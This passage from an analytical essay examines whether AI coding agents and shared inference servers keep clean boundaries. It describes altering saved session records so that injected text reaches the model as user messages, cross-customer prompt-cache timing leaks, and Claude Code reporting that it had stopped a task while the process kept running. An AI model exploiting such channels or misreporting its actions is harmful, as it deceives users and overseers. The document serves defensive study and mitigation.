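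Documentation often doesn't show whether the software enforces a boundary or only instructs the model to respect it. Li and colleagues therefore tested 25 of the mechanisms in thirteen experiments on Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI. Each run started in a fresh, isolated environment without internet access. In some runs, a fixed script replaced the model to show what the software permits regardless of the model's decisions. In others, the same language model controlled all three programs. The results matched the documentary analysis for 16 mechanisms, refined it for 7 and changed its conclusion for 2.

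Two of the findings matter most for where an agent's boundary lies. The first is that deleting an agent's memory file does not completely remove its text. All three programs load the file into the agent's next session, but a copy of the text remains in the record of the earlier session. Anyone who tests an agent's reliance on a note by deleting it therefore has to check the session records too.

The second concerns those records. Each program saves a session to files on the user's machine and loads them when the session resumes. Li and colleagues altered the saved record before resuming. All three programs accepted the altered record in all eight runs, and the model received the new text as a message from the user. Altering the record requires write access to the user's files, which other programs on the same account often have. The agent may have it too. Claude Code and Codex CLI could both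 rewrite their own session records when running without permission checks.

If we count the record as internal, an alteration bypasses the blanket just as a colleague's edit to the agent's notes does. A researcher could easily miss this, because the session record is also the obvious log to use as the blanket. The altered record contains the new text, so once the record is known, learning that someone altered it adds no information about the session. The independence test would pass, and the new text would look like an ordinary sensory state. The researcher would need a separate copy of the original messages to see that the user never sent it.

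The record of an agent's actions can be wrong too. When Claude Code tried to stop a background task, it reported success and removed the task from its list of active tasks, but in all five runs the process kept running. Such a process can keep changing files even though it is no longer on the list.

These experiments test whether a boundary holds, and Li and colleagues say that the experiments do not measure how often an attack succeeds. What can happen and how often it happens can differ greatly. In the scripted runs, an agent could overwrite a colleague's simultaneous edit in all three programs, because only one of Claude Code's tools checked whether the file had changed. Yet when a real model was in control, it kept the colleague's edit in all 99 valid runs, usually by rereading the file before writing. By the interval Li and colleagues use, 99 runs without a loss are compatible with a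 true loss rate of up to about 4%.

The agents' knowledge of the date shows the same gap between possible and actual influence. A false date in a file reached the model but changed nothing in 30 runs, because the agents checked the computer's clock. A false time from a tool also reached the model, and the agents accepted it in all 15 runs.

The results also come from one model, specific versions of the programs, and runs without a person at the keyboard. Eight successes in eight runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 68%. The runs show that the channel exists, but nobody has measured how often session records change between sessions in ordinary use.

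### How other people's requests change a computation

For a model treated as a mathematical function with fixed weights, the context tokens are a perfect blanket for a single computation. But a shared server computes that function only approximately, and the rounding errors can depend on other users' requests.

Servers process several requests together, in a batch, to use the hardware more efficiently. The size of the batch can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Since computers round after each addition, the order can affect the result. For example, a typical computer calculates (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, because it rounds 0.1 + 10²⁰ to 10²⁰, but it calculates 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1.

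In a language model, these differences slightly change the scores of the possible next tokens. If the two highest-scoring tokens are nearly tied, the change can reverse their order. The model then predicts every later token from different text.

In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines gave a model the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks tokens, to zero, so that it always chose the token with the highest score. They still got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York", and the other 8 gave it as "New York City".

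According to Thinking Machines, a server that receives exactly the same set of requests gives exactly the same answers. The variation therefore reflects conditions on the server, mainly how busy it is. Eighty different answers can carry at most log₂ 80, or about 6.3 bits, of information about those conditions. The split at the 103rd token accounts for about 0.07 bits.

In this case, the answer depends on the size of the batch, but according to the article, no information leaks between the requests in it. For the user of an agent, server load is still an external state that affects the activations without appearing in the context window, so the tokens are only approximately a blanket.

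In *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning*, Wu and Xu (2026) later measured how good the approximation is. They ran 500 prompts through a seven-billion-parameter model, first one at a time and then in batches of 50. For each prompt, the largest change in any token's score was 0.28 on average, and the highest-scoring token changed for 1.0% of prompts.

They also prove a bound on how far a change in scores can shift the probabilities. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a prompt runs alone or in the batch, the scores change by at most 0.28, and the model samples its next token at a temperature of 1. Their bound implies that the token carries at most about 0.03 bits of information about the coin toss. The true amount is probably much smaller, because the bound holds even for the worst possible pattern of changes.

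In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) compared a small model running alone with the same model in batches of 32. The highest-scoring token changed at 62 of 32,640 steps, or 0.19%. All 62 changes happened where the top two scores were less than 0.05 apart, and running the model alone twice produced no changes. If each step had an independent 0.19% chance of a change, about 85% of 1,000-step answers would contain at least one.

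They also found that one measurement can miss the effect. The table shows the share of steps at which batching changed the gap between the top two scores by any amount, even if the top-scoring token stayed the same.

| Length of text (tokens) | Batch of 8 | Batch of 16 | Batch of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 53.8% | 54.8% | 54.8% |
| 320 | 54.1% | 54.3% | 0% |
| 384 | 53.5% | 54.3% | 0% |
| 512 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

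Someone who tested only 512-token texts would have concluded that other requests have no influence. The zeros arise because the software happens to add numbers in the same order for some combinations of text length and batch size. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty warn against relying on these zeros, which may be specific to one model and one type of hardware.

In a related test, batch sizes of 16, 32 and 64 produced identical statistics, which suggests that the software used the same order of addition for all three. Reusing an order in this way limits how much information about other users' requests can reach the agent. If the software chooses among only four orders at each step, each choice can carry at most two bits about those requests, however long they are.

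It is harder to test whether the contents of the other requests matter. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, varied which requests ran at the same time and checked whether models still refused harmful ones. The study found no overall effect, but it could easily have missed a small one, because it could detect only a change of at least 4.7 percentage points and could confirm that the requests had shared a batch in only 22.1% of cases.

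This problem is worse for customers of a commercial service. *Instability Floors* (2026), a paper on audits of medical AI agents, points out that the batch depends on who else is using the service, which an outside auditor usually cannot control or observe. An auditor may therefore see that answers vary but be unable to tell how much of the variation came from other users.

### Shared prompt caches

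Earlier requests can also influence later ones through the server, because providers store conversation openings and reload them to save work. In exact arithmetic, reloading would add no new influence, but in practice it changes how the server does the rest of the computation, which causes the same kind of rounding differences as batching.

*Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) measures this for agents, using 80 tasks in which a model makes a series of tool calls. The experiment ran one request at a time to rule out effects from batching, and it used no random draws. Repeated runs matched in every token and every reported probability when the reuse of stored openings was switched off. Switching it on changed the course of 36% to 91% of the tasks, depending on the model and the software.

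That comparison shows that the stored computation matters, but not that earlier requests do. Another test ran the same tasks twice on one server with reuse switched on. One of the serving programs, llama.cpp, also stores whole past conversations by default. With this feature on, 31 of the 80 tasks differed between the two runs, compared with 1 of 80 with it off. When the researchers restored the cache to the same state before each request, the answers repeated exactly. So what the server had processed earlier affected what the agent did next, even though the request contained no trace of it.

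All the requests in this experiment came from the researchers. If only one agent uses a server, we can count the cache as part of the agent, and the agent's earlier requests explain the cache's contents. If several customers share a cache, it becomes another case of read-write coupling, because each customer's requests can both change it and draw on it. In a test of the effect on results, using school mathematics problems, individual answers changed between right and wrong, but overall accuracy did not detectably change.

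Shared caches also leak information. A server can start answering sooner if it has already processed the opening of a prompt, so the response time may reveal that someone else recently sent the same opening. In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 17 providers for prompt caching in September and October 2024. They compared response times for new random prompts with those for prompts whose openings they had already sent. They detected caching at eight providers, seven of which shared a cache between unrelated customers. After they reported this to the providers, at least five made changes.

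A newer test suggests that the changes reduced cache sharing between customers but did not end it. In *CacheProbe*, Fahey (2026) tested OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks in late 2025 and found no sharing between accounts when customers used these providers directly. Sharing returned for all three when requests went through OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests on to many providers. OpenRouter used its own account with each provider by default, so the provider treated all of OpenRouter's customers as one. Every Groq test between different customers found a shared cache, compared with only 4.8% of requests for OpenAI. When customers supplied their own account keys, Fahey no longer detected any sharing.

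An agent's prompts contain its instructions and often the files it has read. If another customer learns about them from the server's cache, whether this counts as exfiltration depends on where we draw the boundary. If the boundary encloses the model, sending a prompt to the server is an internal step, and whatever the other customer learns has left the agent without passing through an active state. If the server is outside the boundary, every prompt is an active state and nothing has bypassed the blanket, but the model is then outside the agent too.

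Neither audit shows how much information leaks in ordinary use. Both used random prompts that nobody else would send by chance, which makes it easy to prove that a cache is shared. A real observer would have to guess how a prompt begins and could learn only whether someone had recently sent one with that opening. With the same channel, the amount of information depends entirely on what people send. A perfectly reliable answer carries one bit if the chance that someone sent the opening is one half, but only about 0.01 bits on average if the chance is one in a thousand.

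### Building the boundary

Developers can close many of these channels, and some have already built software that does. The approaches below work at different levels, so an agent may need several of them.

**Memory layers.** Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues (2026), in *Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents*, propose putting a separate program between agents and their memory stores, because an agent's memory has several writers, including the agent, its user, other agents and the organisation that runs it. In their design, each memory includes a record of its source. Before a new entry can affect an agent, the program adds it, merges it with an existing one, sets it aside or rejects it. Separate namespaces keep the memories of different users and projects apart.

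This would make a colleague's edit to an agent's notes a recorded input rather than a silent change in an internal state. It works only if every write goes through the program, and someone who can edit the underlying files or database directly can bypass it. A recorded entry can also be false. Jayaram and colleagues have built only part of the design, and they tested whether it makes agents more reliable at their tasks, not whether it catches every write.

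Session records need a similar safeguard. Li and colleagues call for a log outside the agent that the agent can add to but not change, and for programs to verify a saved session before loading it. A trustworthy separate copy would expose the altered records in their experiment, but not an error in the original messages.

**Runtimes that check effects and data flows.** Zhang (2026), in *Agent libOS*, describes a runtime, a program that runs an agent and controls its access to files, networks and other resources. The agent can learn new skills or write itself new tools, but this does not give it permission to affect anything new. At the point where each action would take effect, the runtime checks that the agent has permission for that resource, that the action falls within the limits of the current task, and that any required human approval is in place.

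A second set of checks controls where data can go. The runtime labels information with its source and sensitivity, and keeps those labels as the information moves between parts of the system. Before sending information outside the system, it checks whether the recipient may receive information with those labels. For especially sensitive data, a person may have to approve that specific transfer. The runtime also records what it is about to do before it contacts an outside service, so a crash doesn't erase evidence of the attempt.

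For a Markov blanket, the records matter more than the permissions, because even a permitted web search brings in information, so permission does not make the agent independent of its environment. If every effect and every transfer passes through one program that records it, the log can come close to the complete history that the path condition requires. EviCraft's program did this for a game with a single connection, and Zhang attempts it for files, commands and remote services.

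In Zhang's tests, the agents completed all 33 tasks. None of the 119 effects examined was unauthorised, and the runtime did not wrongly refuse any. Another 42 runs used real language models, and the 12 complete workflows among them all finished safely and successfully. These are good results, but the developer chose the cases, so they can't be used to estimate success rates on other tasks or against determined attackers.

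Zhang also lists the runtime's limits. Text from outside can still change the model's plans, a permitted recipient can pass information on, and an administrator with database access can alter the records. The rule that recording comes first has one planned exception, which lets the runtime inspect a code repository before it has authorised an operation there. Since the runtime controls the agent's actions and not the arithmetic on a provider's server, it does not remove the influence of batching.

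Adding numbers in the same order whatever the batch size removes the batch's influence on the model's answers. When Thinking Machines did this, all 1,000 answers to the Feynman prompt were identical. But the method was slower, taking 42 to 55 seconds instead of 26 to produce 1,000 short answers in a separate test.

Kadadekar tested batch-independent software on 55 prompts whose answers had previously seemed to change with the batch. With the standard software, the answers to 22 prompts changed category, for example from refusing a request to complying with it. With the batch-independent version, every answer stayed the same word for word. This is strong evidence that batching caused the changes, though the test covered only small models and one version of the serving software.

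Training can reduce the problem without slowing the server down. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty trained a model to leave a larger gap between its two highest-scoring tokens. The share of answers that changed when the model ran in a batch instead of alone fell from 53.8% to 38.1%, and accuracy fell by 1.3 to 2.9 percentage points. This does not restore the boundary, because more than a third of answers still depended on the batch.

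A provider could instead record the influences it cannot remove. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) advises anyone who needs an exact replay to record the state of the cache, how the server forms batches, and the versions of the model and software. If other people's requests matter only by changing the order in which the server adds numbers, the blanket needs to include that order but not the requests themselves. This would add much less to the blanket than the search company's updates or a colleague's entire repository would. The provider would have to supply the record, because customers cannot see it.

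Even if the server's arithmetic were perfectly consistent and its answers identical, an observer could still learn about a shared cache from response times. Fahey's tests of direct access suggest that separate caches for each customer remove this channel, but they do not address batching.

Few of these protections have reached ordinary products. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveyed 21 agent systems in commercial or public use as of April 2026. Sixteen let users limit which files or services an agent can reach, 15 asked users to approve individual actions, and 14 let users write rules for the agent. None offered labels that show which data to trust or where it may go. Users can therefore close some channels, but they have no built-in way to track information through the channels that remain open.
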